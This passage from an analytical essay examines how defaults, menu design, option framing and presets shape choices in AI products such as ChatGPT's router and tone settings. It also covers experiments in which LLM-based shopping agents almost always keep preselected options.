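A default in ChatGPT affected far more people than any of these experiments. Some of ChatGPT's models answer at once. Others, known as reasoning models, work through a problem first, which tends to give better answers to hard questions but can take minutes. Until August 2025, users who wanted a reasoning model generally had to select it from a list called the model picker. On a typical day, fewer than 1 per cent of free users and 7 per cent of subscribers to the Plus plan used one.

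OpenAI then released GPT-5, which its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe as "a single auto-switching system". According to Fortune (2025), its router switched to deeper reasoning behind the scenes when a question needed it. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that daily use of reasoning models had risen to 7 per cent among free users and 24 per cent among Plus users. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) took the figures from before the release as a sign that few people had used the model picker to upgrade from GPT-4o.

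The arrangement lasted four months for most people. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan. From then on they got a fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, drawing on reporting by Wired, cites a source familiar with the matter who said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning took so long. OpenAI told Wired that feedback from free and Go users showed they preferred the standard chat. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

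The rise from under 1 to 7 per cent and the drop in daily users reflect a mix of at least four things: the router's choices, users' inertia, their ignorance of the picker, and their dislike of waiting. The rise therefore can't be attributed to the default alone, and the drop doesn't prove that people didn't want what the default gave them.

The router limits what the August figures can show. At launch only paying users had a model picker, so free users did not choose between reasoning and other models. OpenAI decided which messages went to a reasoning model, and looser rules might have raised the figure to 30 per cent. Altman's numbers also count people, not messages. If the router had sent 1 message in 100 to a reasoning model, someone who wrote seven messages a day would have had about a 7 per cent chance of being counted that day.

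Many of those people may not have known. In a September 2025 statement that Willison reproduced, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that a related router for sensitive conversations worked message by message and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Plus figure is even harder to interpret, because Plus subscribers could also select GPT-5 Thinking themselves. OpenAI also withdrew its older models from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, as Willison noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, so the figures compare two quite different menus. They were also measured in a week when people were trying out something new.

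The low figures from before August could reflect inertia or ignorance. Some users may have known that a reasoning model would do better but not made the effort to select it, while others may not have known about the picker and so never turned anything down. The Decoder believes that most users don't know ChatGPT has different models, which would make ignorance the larger cause. OpenAI could test this by telling a random group of users what reasoning models do, without changing the menu, and giving another group a one-tap button with no explanation. If the explanation raised use, ignorance was holding people back, and if the button did, the obstacle was probably effort.

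In August 2026, OpenAI gave free and Go users a similar button, marked Think. That month it also changed their default model to GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest in its family. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* pointed out that the button makes Luna reason for longer and doesn't call a stronger model. OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than the previous free default. Either way, the comparison is imperfect because pressing Think now gives users something different from what the router supplied in 2025.

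The reported fall in daily users is the best evidence that people disliked waiting, because they were reacting to waits they had experienced. OpenAI also shortened two thinking-time settings in January 2026 because it had seen that, among people who had opted in, ["users prefer faster responses"]. That preference may depend heavily on the question. Ruth might resent a two-minute wait for a recipe and gladly accept one for a critique of her interview answers, and a drop in overall use doesn't separate those reactions. GPT-5's coolness was also putting people off early in the same period.

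Users who take a default as advice could be misled here. Ruth might assume that OpenAI chose GPT-5.2 Instant because it suited her questions. It was also the cheapest model to run, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, and a company that wants more daily users has a reason to favour speed.

Gizmodo also presumed that free users would have to select Thinking again on every visit. That would be an important difference from Warmth. Once Ruth sets Warmth to More, it stays there unless she changes it, so inertia favours her choice. If Thinking resets, she is back at OpenAI's default on each visit and has to remember to select Thinking whenever a question is hard.

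### Agents that meet a default

AI agents increasingly decide for people whether to keep a default setting. An agent can open a website, read the options and click on one for its user. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents called dots, which run continuously on their own cloud computers and can continue a user's work between conversations.

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether defaults affect such agents. In a simulated grocery shop, 3,600 agents built on six language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had to buy one of two products in six categories. A third of the agents found one product in each pair already selected, a third found one labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category, and the rest saw neither. Half of each group reasoned extensively before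 acting.

Both nudges worked. Extensive reasoning reduced the share of agents that kept the preselected product from 92 to 86 per cent, but raised the share that followed the customer-satisfaction label from 96 to 98 per cent. The reduction came mainly from each company's flagship model, and the increase mainly from the smaller models.

Two months later, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Decision Models*, repeated the experiment with a newer kind of system. A decision model takes a situation and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, without writing any text. They tested three, Jev from TypeSafe AI, Decision-1 from Microsoft and d1 from Liquid AI, with 600 shopping trips each. An average trip took 5.8 seconds and cost about a tenth of a US cent.

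| Condition | Decision-1 | Jev | d1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target product preselected | 97.5% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Target product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction | 75% | 82% | 96% |

Without a nudge, the three models chose the target product 47 to 49 per cent of the time. Each product in a pair was the target in half the trips, so a model that bought the same brand every time would have scored 50 per cent. The scores are therefore not good evidence that the models were choosing almost at random, which is how Kaltenpoth and colleagues read them.

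The jump to over 97 per cent has two possible explanations. The models may have had preferences between the products, in which case the default overrode nearly all of them. Or they may have been close to indifferent, in which case a slight pull would have been enough, because the software always carried out the option with the highest probability, even if that was only 51 per cent. The result shows that a default almost always settled the choice, but not how strong its influence was.

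The explanations for human behavior don't carry over easily to these systems, which don't get tired and have no groceries of their own to lose. The agents may have treated a page with a product already selected as a finished step and moved on. In the task as Kaltenpoth and colleagues describe it, they also weren't given any shopper's preferences to follow. An agent that knew its user disliked a product might well have deselected it, and an experiment that included this information would be better evidence of how agents treat the people they work for.

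Suppose Ruth asks an agent to set up a new assistant for her interview practice and doesn't mention tone. The agent will probably leave warmth at the maker's default, so Ruth will have a setting she didn't choose. This is an extrapolation, because these experiments involved groceries rather than a settings page, but the tasks are similar. In both, the agent reads a web page, finds an option already selected and has no instruction to change it.

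She can still correct it later if the replies annoy her. The agent doesn't have to live with the replies, so it has no such reason to go back. People will also respond to a default in different ways, because some care about tone and some don't, while agents running on the same model may nearly all do the same thing. A company that changed a default could therefore change almost every account that agents set up from then on. Judging by Halimeh and colleagues' results, a more deliberate agent might not solve the problem, because a "most popular" badge could influence its choice instead of preselection.

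Decision models may also take over the router's job of choosing which model should handle a request, which Kaltenpoth and colleagues list as one use for decision models. If one model on the list is already selected, a decision model might send it nearly every question, and the user would see only the answer.

Ruth can reduce the risk by telling the agent what she wants from her practice sessions before it opens the settings, and by asking afterwards for a list of the settings it left unchanged. Some of those defaults may suit her. In ChatGPT's products, for example, Computer History, which records activity across a user's apps, starts switched off, so an agent that kept the default would protect her privacy. But a beta feature that predicts the user's next message in the coding tool Codex starts switched on, and keeping that default would give her a feature she never asked for.

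## The range on offer and the options alongside

Ruth's Warmth menu lists More, Default and Less, and her choice may depend on seeing all three together. An option can look moderate because it sits between more extreme ones, or good because it is next to a plainly worse one. A menu effect is a change in what people choose caused by which other options are on offer. Researchers have studied menu effects since the early 1980s, often by asking students to choose between imaginary products. The main experiments used goods, gambles and shapes on a screen, so applying their results to AI settings is an extrapolation.

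### The pull of the middle option

The compromise effect is the tendency for an option to become more popular when it is in the middle. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested it on 372 marketing students, who chose among products that differed in two respects. For example, calculators with more functions were also more likely to need repair within two years. Simonson drew up five calculators along this trade-off and showed each student three neighbouring ones.

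| Functions and chance of repair | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 functions, 1% | 5% | – | – |
| 16 functions, 3% | 48% | 26% | – |
| 24 functions, 5% | 47% | 45% | 36% |
| 32 functions, 7% | – | 29% | 40% |
| 40 functions, 9% | – | – | 24% |

In the first set, the 16-function calculator was in the middle and was about as popular as the 24-function one. The second set included a new 32-function model, which put the 24-function model in the middle, and 45 per cent chose the 24-function model while 26 per cent chose the 16-function one. One would expect the opposite, because the 32-function model should have taken customers mainly from the 24-function model, which was most like it. Across all the products Simonson used to test the effect, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was in the middle.

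Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, found the same thing with pictures and prices from a shopping catalogue. Offered a Minolta camera at $169.99 and another at $239.99, 106 students split evenly. When another 115 students could also choose a $469.99 model, 22 per cent chose the cheapest camera, 57 per cent the middle one and 21 per cent the most expensive. Adding the third camera reduced the cheapest one's share but not the middle one's. The pattern held when students looked through five cameras before choosing, so the third camera's effect wasn't just from giving them a better idea of the market.

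Simonson proposed that people who are unsure of their tastes look for a reason to choose, and that a middle option is easy to defend. He tested this by warning some students that their classmates would evaluate their choices, but the warning made almost no difference to the compromise effect in the main study. Simonson and Tversky later proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on an audience, in which people compare the options with one another and give disadvantages more weight than advantages. An extreme option has a large disadvantage compared with the opposite extreme, while a middle option has only small ones. This is loss aversion again, but the reference point is the neighbouring options rather than the default.

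An adjacent option can have this effect even if nobody can choose it. In one of Simonson's tests, students chose between a calculator battery with a 12-hour life and a 2 per cent chance of corrosion and one with a 14-hour life and a 4 per cent chance. The 14-hour battery was chosen by 43 per cent of them. Other students also saw a 16-hour battery with a 6 per cent chance of corrosion, listed as unavailable, and 60 per cent of them chose the 14-hour one. Many apps show free users options that only subscribers can select. If Ruth's menu had a locked "Much more" setting, "More" might start to look like the moderate choice.

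*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) combined 142 experimental results and found that people choose middle options significantly more often than others, though the size of the effect varied widely with the experiment's design. The effect was more likely to appear when the options were described without numbers, as they are on the Warmth menu.

In other ways, ChatGPT's menu is a poor test of the effect. The middle option is also the default, so if Ruth keeps it, the reason could be inertia, trust in OpenAI or a preference for the middle. Simonson's students could also see what they gave up by moving along the scale, whereas the menu shows only warmth. Someone who sees no drawback to warmth has little reason to stop halfway. Ruth suspects that encouragement makes her stop rehearsing, so she is more likely to choose a compromise.

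Adding a middle option to a menu can draw more users from one end than from the other. When Simonson and Tversky offered students a cheap Emerson cassette player and an expensive Sony, they split 51 to 49. When a mid-priced Sony was also on offer, the Emerson's share fell to 9 per cent and the expensive Sony's to 43. Simonson and Tversky suspected that people mind having the lowest quality more than paying the highest price. If "less warmth" sounds to users like an inferior product, a middle option could draw far more users from Less than from More.

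### Decoys and the rule they break

Most theories of choice in 1982 included a rule called regularity, that adding an option can't raise the share of an option already on the menu. If A is a short menu and B is the same menu with something added, then for any option x in A

share of x in A ≥ share of x in B.

The rule follows if people have fixed rankings. Someone who picks Default from the longer menu ranks it above everything else there, so she would pick it from the shorter one too.

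Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, mention a diner who never orders the most expensive dish on the menu, and who will therefore order that dish once the restaurant adds a more expensive one. In their own experiment, which didn't depend on anyone having such a rule, 153 business students chose among options in six product categories, including cars and beers. One beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and was rated 50 out of 100 for quality, and another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. Some students also saw a third beer that was rated 70 but cost $3.00.

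The third beer is a decoy. It costs more than the $2.60 beer and is no better, though its quality is higher than the $1.80 beer's. Only about 2 per cent of choices went to decoys, yet on average a decoy raised the share of the option it made look good by 9.2 percentage points. This attraction effect varied widely even within the beer category, where the four decoys changed the share of the beer they were meant to help by 20, 18, 10 and −8 points.

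The effect became a standard example of irrational choice, but Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, reported 38 studies that cast doubt on how often it happens outside experiments. In one, 507 people chose between a 73 per cent chance of winning $197 and a 28 per cent chance of winning $516. The decoy was a 23 per cent chance of winning $507. When the chances appeared as numbers, the decoy doubled the share choosing the riskier gamble, from 14 to 28 per cent. When they appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share rose from 24 to 26 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

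The other studies followed a similar pattern.

| How people learned about the options | Tests | Significant attraction effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers with a picture or description | 5 | 2 |
| At least one quality they could see, taste or otherwise judge without numbers | 27 | 0 |

In one of those 27 tests, adding an unappealing brand of bottled water cut the share of the brand it was meant to help from 70 to 52 per cent. Yang and Lynn's *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) similarly reports only 11 reliable effects from 91 attempts.

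Frederick and colleagues thought numbers might matter because people can use them to compare rates of exchange, which they can't do with a photograph of a hotel room. Suppose one car costs $10,000 more than another and goes 10 miles further on a gallon, so each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000. If a third car costs $7,000 more than the second and goes only one mile further, the second looks like a bargain.

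According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect can fail when people already strongly prefer one of the original options, can't easily see that the decoy is worse, differ in how they weigh the attributes, or find the decoy especially appealing or repellent. This objection has some force against Frederick and colleagues' fruit study, in which the decoy was a mouldy orange. Many people know whether they prefer apples or oranges, and the mould may have put some of them off oranges altogether. But the objection can't account for every failure, because in 2021 Trendl and colleagues avoided all these problems in a study of choices between films and still found no effect.

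Numerals don't seem to be essential either. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a robust effect in choices between apartments, whether people saw numbers or bar graphs. In *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, the effect appeared with star-like shapes chosen so that the decoy was much more clearly inferior to one of them than to the other. With rectangles, where that difference was weaker, there was no effect on average. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) describes the effect as large with numbers or graphs of numbers and very rare with real objects or pictures of them. Most likely, a decoy works when people can see at a glance which option it is inferior to, and this is seldom obvious with everyday objects.

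That makes a decoy effect on Ruth's choice of tone unlikely. ChatGPT's presets have names and no numbers, and none of them is just a worse version of Friendly. Lists of subscription plans are much closer to the beer experiment because they often set a monthly price against a usage limit. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, gives a newspaper's old subscription offer as a real example of the decoy effect. Lang reviewed 460 tests of 15 menu effects and found that the attraction and compromise effects had the best support in realistic settings, although most of the research didn't make people pay for what they chose.

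A list of AI models could contain a decoy by accident. Suppose a company leaves an old model on its price list at the same price as a faster and more accurate successor. Few customers are likely to pick the old model, but its presence could draw customers from a cheaper model to the successor. If the list doesn't describe how the models perform, many customers won't know that the old one is worse, and the effect should mostly disappear.

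### Adding "Much more" to the menu

Suppose 100 users choose a warmth setting from Less, Default and More, and 100 similar users can also choose Much more. The figures below are invented and assume that ten people in each group would like more warmth than More provides.

| Option | Original menu | Longer menu, stable preferences | Longer menu, mild compromise effect | Longer menu, strong compromise effect |
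|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Default | 50 | 50 | 42 | 35 |
| More | 30 | 20 | 28 | 35 |
| Much more | – | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If preferences are stable, the ten people who had settled for More switch to Much more, and everyone else chooses as before. If there is a strong compromise effect, those ten still switch, but 15 people who would have chosen Default now choose More because it is no longer the most extreme option. The share choosing More rises from 30 to 35 per cent, which violates regularity and could not result from any set of fixed rankings.

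The mild version is harder to detect. Eight people move from Default to More, ten leave More for Much more, and the share on More falls from 30 to 28 per cent. Regularity holds, and Simonson and Tversky point out that it can hold even when there is a compromise effect. The drop in Default from 50 to 42 per cent suggests the effect. If rankings were fixed, the eight people who left Default must have gone to Much more, which means they rank Much more above Default and Default above More. Someone might want an assistant that is either neutral or gushing and dislike anything in between, but eight people in a hundred seems too many.

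Adding Much more could also give people a sensible reason to move from Default to More, because it suggests that More is milder than they had assumed. OpenAI could distinguish this from a compromise effect by showing a sample reply beside each option, so that users with either menu would know how warm More is. If some of them still moved from Default to More when Much more was added, the more likely cause would be More's position on the menu.

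The slider studies described earlier can't answer this question, because neither Jayasiriwardene and colleagues nor Jahanbakhsh and colleagues varied how far a slider went.

### What "More" is measured from

Adding an extreme option can also change how far apart the others seem. Frederick and colleagues give the example of someone comparing a bucket of tepid water with a bucket of warm water. After feeling a hot bucket, the person will think the first two are more alike. In the same way, adding "Much more" could make the step from "Default" to "More" seem smaller, and so easier to take.

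The evidence that stretching the range changes choices is weaker. Huber and colleagues tested some decoys that stretched an attribute's range moderately and others that stretched it further. Both kinds raised the target's share by 13 points, but the second should have raised it more if stretching the range were the whole cause. Simonson and Tversky also cite a 1983 experiment by Huber and Puto in which a wider range had no significant effect.

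A scale's range has a clearer effect on how people describe themselves. In 1985 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how much television they watched each day. The answers on one form ran from up to half an hour to more than two and a half hours, and those on the other from up to two and a half hours to more than four and a half. About 16 per cent of people given the first form reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with about 38 per cent of those given the second. Schwarz and colleagues proposed that people assume the middle of a scale is typical and place themselves around it.

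Ruth may read the Warmth menu in the same way. Default is in the middle, so she could easily assume that it is moderately warm. But its position means only that OpenAI offers a warmer option and a cooler one. Default would still be in the middle if it were warmer than every other assistant's default. A user who thinks of herself as fairly reserved might choose Less on one company's menu and Default on another's, and get much the same replies.

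More and Less also don't mean the same size of change on every control. On OpenAI's help page, More warmth means sounding more sincere and kind, while More emojis means using "slightly more" of them. The page describes Less emojis almost as a fixed rule, with few in chatty replies and none in informational ones. If the default changes, a fixed rule should give more consistent results than "slightly more" does.

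Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the default uses four emojis in a typical chatty reply and More adds one. If OpenAI then cuts the default to one, More gives two. Someone who selected More because she likes emojis now gets half as many as people on Default used to get, though her settings page looks the same. A user who wants about two emojis would have picked Less before the change and More after it, with no change in taste. OpenAI did reduce the default's emojis in May 2026, but it hasn't said that More adds a fixed amount.

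Users may also bring their own reference point. In another of Simonson and Tversky's experiments, students chose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or compact discs. In the first three choices, an extra coupon meant giving up $15 in cash for some students and $5 for others. Everyone then faced the same two choices, at $10 a coupon. In these later choices, the group that had started at $5 chose the gift with more cash 73 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the group that had started at $15. The students knew that one of them would receive a gift they had chosen, and the earlier prices gave them no information about what a coupon was worth to them.

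Similarly, a person who moves from a gushing assistant to a restrained one might choose "More" because the new assistant's default seems cold by comparison, while someone new to AI would be happy with "Default". The finding may not carry over to tone settings, though, because the students were choosing gifts and made their later choices only minutes after the earlier ones.

A designer could make the labels less dependent on a default that changes by describing the replies themselves, as Jayasiriwardene and colleagues did for the two ends of their Subservience slider. OpenAI could add the sample replies from its help page to the menu if it updated them whenever the model changed.

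### Whether a menu can have too many options

A longer menu might also put people off choosing, or leave them less satisfied with what they choose. Researchers call this choice overload. A meta-analysis of 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants, found an average effect of virtually zero. Results varied widely, with some experiments finding strong overload and others finding that extra options helped.

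In 2015 the marketing researchers Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman combined 99 results to find out when choice overload occurs. It was more likely when the options were complex, when the decision was difficult, when people were unsure what they wanted, and when they wanted to spend as little effort as possible. Ruth is unsure how warm she wants an assistant to be and has an interview to prepare for, so she could plausibly experience it too.

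Even so, a fourth level of warmth probably wouldn't trouble her, because the levels have an obvious order and she can find her place without comparing every pair. The seven presets are harder to choose from because Candid, Quirky and Efficient don't lie on a single scale, and she would have to try each one to learn what its name means. Extra controls can also cause problems that users don't notice while choosing, such as the trouble people had recognizing their own feeds in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' experiment.

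Overload would also be easy to miss in an AI product. A shop loses a sale when a shopper gives up, but a user who gives up on a settings page keeps the default and carries on chatting. If OpenAI doubled the number of presets and more people stayed on Default, it might conclude that they liked Default. It would learn more by counting the people who open the list, try two or three presets and then go back to the one they started with.

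## Adding, removing and starting from a preset

ChatGPT's Warmth control changes one trait, but a preset such as Friendly or Efficient changes several together and becomes the starting point for later changes. Ruth may want to remove some friendliness after picking Friendly, or add some after picking Efficient. Option framing means presenting the same options differently, for example as things to add or things to remove. The main experiments on it involved cars and other products, and the few relevant AI studies don't test it directly.

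### Ten options on a car

*Choosing What I Want Versus Rejecting What I Do Not Want* (Park, Jun and MacInnis, 2000) reported three experiments in which business students imagined buying a product with ten optional features. In the first, 126 students considered a car. One group started from a base model at $12,200 and added the options they wanted, while the other started from a fully equipped model and removed the options they didn't want. Both groups saw the same range of prices. Students who removed options kept an average of 6.91 of the ten, while those who added options chose 4.65. The gaps were smaller in the later experiments.

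| Experiment | Options kept when removing | Options chosen when adding |
|---|---|---|
| Car, 126 students | 6.91 | 4.65 |
| Car, computer or treadmill, no rule about later changes | 6.51 | 6.05 |
| Car, computer or treadmill, no changes allowed after purchase | 6.76 | 5.52 |
| Car, 101 students | 6.90 | 5.96 |

The extra options were mostly ones people cared little about. In the last experiment, both groups took about four of the five most important options, which included anti-lock brakes. Of the five less important ones, such as a leather-wrapped steering wheel, students who removed options kept 2.75 and those who added them chose 1.92. Park and colleagues suggest that people are already sure about the options that matter to them, so the framing mainly affects the rest.

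One explanation is loss aversion. Students who start from the full car lose quality when they remove a feature, while those who start from the base model lose money when they add one, and earlier research had found that people mind losing quality more. Another explanation is that people look for advantages when choosing and for faults when rejecting, and car options have few obvious faults apart from their price. In a 1987 experiment with job applications, more candidates got through to an interview when readers listed the ones to reject than when they listed the ones to accept.

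Regret may also contribute, because people tend to blame themselves more for a bad result when they acted than when they left things alone. This fits the second experiment, where the gap grew from 0.46 options to 1.24 when the dealer allowed no changes after purchase. Ruth can change her preset whenever she likes, so the smaller gap probably applies better to her case.

She also pays nothing to add a trait, which removes one reason for holding back. That might not matter much, since halving the price of the car options reduced the gap only from 2.35 to 2.16, a drop that could easily be due to chance. A bigger difference between traits and car options is that traits can have drawbacks. Ruth knows that encouragement makes her stop rehearsing, so she has a reason to remove it, while a car buyer seldom has a similar reason to remove a sunroof.

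ChatGPT's Cynical preset probably has both strong attractions and strong drawbacks, since the same joke can be funny at first and tiresome a few days later. Chen's *Selection Versus Rejection* describes evidence that people favour such mixed options more when choosing than when rejecting, perhaps because choosing draws attention to good features and rejecting to bad ones. Other findings conflict with this. If it holds for presets, Cynical would do better on a menu where users choose which preset to use than on one where they choose which to hide, as they did on Anthropic's menu of styles.

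In the first experiment, the students who removed options took longer than those who added them (70 seconds compared with 56) and found the decisions harder. Yet they enjoyed the task more and thought they had gotten better value. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys could therefore miss the influence of the starting point, or even take the results as a reason to start everyone from a full product.

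In the last experiment, students with little interest in a car said they were less likely to buy one if they had to start from the full model. Many of their reasons were about money, so the result may not apply to a setting that costs nothing. But someone trying an assistant for the first time could be put off by a preset with every friendly trait turned on, and leave before removing any.

### The order of the decisions

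The order in which people make decisions when customizing a product can affect the result. In *Order in Product Customization Decisions*, Levav, Heitmann and colleagues (2010) reported three field experiments with custom-made suits and cars. Some customers began with the decisions that had the most options, and others with those that had the fewest. The order changed how likely customers were to accept the firm's default, which affected the design of the suits and both the design and price of the cars they bought.

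*Order in Product Customization Decisions* (2008), an earlier summary of the project under the same title, explains the reasoning. Judging options takes mental effort, and people use too much of it early, as if each decision were nearly the last. A customer who begins with the longest lists should therefore start accepting defaults in later decisions, even simple ones, while one who begins with short lists should show little sign of tiring when the long ones arrive. A firm could exploit this by putting an expensive default where customers are likely to be worn out.

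This account draws on the idea that self-control tires with use, but 23 laboratories tried to replicate that effect in 2016 and found almost nothing. Long lists might make people bored or impatient, which could explain the results for suits and cars instead.

Suppose Ruth starts with ChatGPT's seven presets and asks each one the same interview question. By the time she reaches the four Characteristics, she may leave them all on Default. If she sets the Characteristics first, she makes four quick choices and may still have the patience to try the presets. The order should have a weak effect on a menu this short, but it could have a much stronger one on a panel like the 19 value sliders in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' feed experiment.

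A preset would replace that long series of decisions with one. But if Ruth ran out of patience while adjusting it, every trait she hadn't reached would stay as the designer set it.

### Same tastes, different settings

Imagine an assistant that shows four traits as switches. Its Friendly preset turns all four on, and its Efficient preset turns them all off. Ruth starts from Friendly and her friend Dan starts from Efficient, and they have exactly the same tastes. In the table below, each trait has an invented benefit and cost in points. Encouragement, for instance, is pleasant but makes replies less direct. Both of them count every loss twice, as Ruth did in the earlier example of loss aversion:

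- Ruth removes a trait if cost > 2 × benefit.
- Dan adds a trait if benefit > 2 × cost.

| Trait | Benefit | Cost | Weighed evenly | Ruth, from Friendly | Dan, from Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 5 | 1 | On | On | On |
| Encouragement | 3 | 2 | On | On | Off |
| Jokes | 2 | 3 | Off | On | Off |
| Emojis | 1 | 4 | Off | Off | Off |

Ruth keeps the jokes because removing them would gain her 3 points and lose her 2, and she counts that loss as 4. Dan leaves encouragement off because adding it would gain him 3 points and lose him 2, and he also counts the loss as 4. Ruth ends up with three of the traits and Dan with one. They agree about follow-up questions and emojis, where either the gain or the loss is clearly larger, much as Park and colleagues' two groups agreed about the most important car options.

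Neither Ruth nor Dan has lost much. Each gets 4 points, and if they weighed gains and losses evenly, both would turn on follow-up questions and encouragement and get 5. The starting point changes the result only for traits whose benefit and drawback are fairly close, so a mistake about any one of them loses them little. But someone who saw only their settings would think that Ruth wanted a much chattier assistant than Dan did.

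ChatGPT's actual menu doesn't list the traits in each preset. That could make the starting preset matter more, because Ruth can't remove a trait until she notices it in the replies. She might also blame the wrong trait. If the replies feel long-winded, she could turn down warmth when the real cause is that they tend to end with a question.

The short range of each control could leave Ruth and Dan with different settings even without loss aversion. Suppose warmth runs from 0 to 10, Friendly sits at 8 and Efficient at 2, and the control can move warmth up or down by one step of 2 points from the preset. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI may not measure the steps this way. Ruth, starting from Friendly, could then choose 6, 8 or 10, and Dan, starting from Efficient, could choose 0, 2 or 4. If both wanted 5, Ruth would settle for 6 and Dan for 4.

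To measure these effects, OpenAI would have to randomly assign people to one of two starting presets and let both groups reach every combination of traits. If the groups still ended up with different settings, the starting preset would be the likely cause.

### Profiles and descriptions in AI studies

Wampfler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences*, describe Digital Einstein, an animated character that visitors talk to from an armchair. Five physical sliders adjust its vibrancy, conscientiousness, decency, artificiality and neuroticism. Each has five levels, for 3,125 combinations. Wampfler and colleagues write that visitors quickly got used to the sliders, but that adjusting abstract traits one at a time could be demanding. They first added a table of adjectives to explain the traits, then began work on a version with a small set of ready-made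 profiles, each with a brief description. They expect the profiles to be easier to understand but to give people less direct control.

They haven't tested that expectation. Their evaluation covered 635 sessions at two events and analysed the conversations, not how people used the sliders. Sessions averaged only about five turns, which is hardly enough to learn what five sliders do, so a profile might suit those visitors better than it would suit daily users of an assistant. Choosing a profile also fixes all five traits, leaving visitors nothing to add or remove, so even comparing profiles with sliders would not show how a preset affects later changes.

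A description of an AI might affect how people use it even when they can't adjust it. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the US wrote two short pieces while GPT-4o suggested words they could accept or ignore. The topics included a favourite food and a request for two weeks' leave. Some participants first saw a bar chart of the AI's values, such as the importance it assigned to family, work and religion. The researchers made the chart from GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs.

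Participants who saw the chart just before writing took 23.8 per cent of their text from the AI, compared with 36.4 per cent for those who saw no chart. Their pieces were also less alike. Two other groups answered the 15 questions about themselves before seeing a chart, and one of them saw their own answers next to the AI's. Neither group relied on the AI significantly less than the people who saw no chart. Gao and colleagues report an average reduction of 20 per cent across all three groups.

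The order of the tasks makes the largest reduction hard to interpret. People who saw no chart answered the 15 questions before writing, while the group with the largest reduction answered them afterwards. Answering the questions first might have tired people and made them accept more suggestions, in which case the chart would explain only part of the reduction. The fairer comparison is between the people who saw no chart and those who answered the questions and then saw only the AI's values, and that difference wasn't significant. The analysis also treated each person's two pieces as if different people had written them, which probably made the main result look more certain than it was.

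If the chart did have an effect, it did so even though most of the AI's suggestions were neutral with respect to the values the chart showed. The name of a preset could work similarly. Ruth might discount praise from an assistant labelled Friendly but believe the same sentence from one labelled Candid.

Gao and colleagues didn't let anyone choose the AI's values or switch to a different AI, so their experiment can't show whether a description would change which preset people pick. Everyone who saw a chart saw the same values for the AI. The chart may have worked because people disagreed with those particular values, or because it reminded them that an AI can have a slant at all. People whose values were further from the AI's relied on it less, which supports the first explanation, but they may be people who would have written more for themselves anyway.

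A researcher could test how descriptions affect choices by showing half of a menu's users a short description of what each preset prioritizes and the other half only the names. If the two groups picked different presets, a blind comparison of replies could show whether the people who read the descriptions had chosen presets that suited them better.

### The case for presets

No one will try all 567 combinations on ChatGPT's menu, but users can easily compare its seven presets. Some participants in Jayasiriwardene and colleagues' eight-slider study asked for presets too. Presets save the most effort for people who care least about tone, and one that is roughly right may be all they need.

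Presets can also help people recognize what they want when they couldn't have specified it. Suppose Ruth gives the Candid preset her answer to "Why are you leaving your job?" and it replies that she sounds like she's complaining about her manager. She sees at once that this is the help she has been missing. To get the same reply using sliders, she would have needed to know which traits produce it. She might have raised a slider for disagreement and gotten an assistant that argued with everything.

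People also sometimes want a combination of traits. Standard models of product choice assume that a product's value is the sum of its features' values, an assumption Levav and colleagues set out to test. It seems especially doubtful for personalities. TechRadar's reviewer liked a cynical assistant with extra warmth and enthusiasm, but might have found the cynicism harsh or the warmth cloying on its own. Someone who changes one slider at a time and undoes every change that makes things worse could miss such a combination, but a preset can provide it in one step.

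Companies could save users even more effort by recommending a preset based on their past conversations. Dieckmann, Wentzel and Mendl-Heinisch (2020), in *When the First Is Not the Worst*, tested a fictional product configurator and found that a personalized starting point can strengthen the default effect. If the same happens with AI, Ruth would probably change less of a preset labelled "chosen for you" than of one she had picked herself. That would help her if the recommendation were accurate, but she would also be less likely to correct a bad one.

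Park and colleagues proposed testing whether people who see both framings together realize the two tasks are equivalent. Ruth can try something similar on the imaginary menu with four switches. She could start from Friendly and remove what she doesn't want, then start again from Efficient and add what she wants. Both attempts would leave follow-up questions on and emojis off, so she can stop thinking about those. The results would differ on encouragement and jokes. For each of these, she could ask for the same reply with and without it and see which version helps her prepare.

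## How a setting can change what a person goes on wanting

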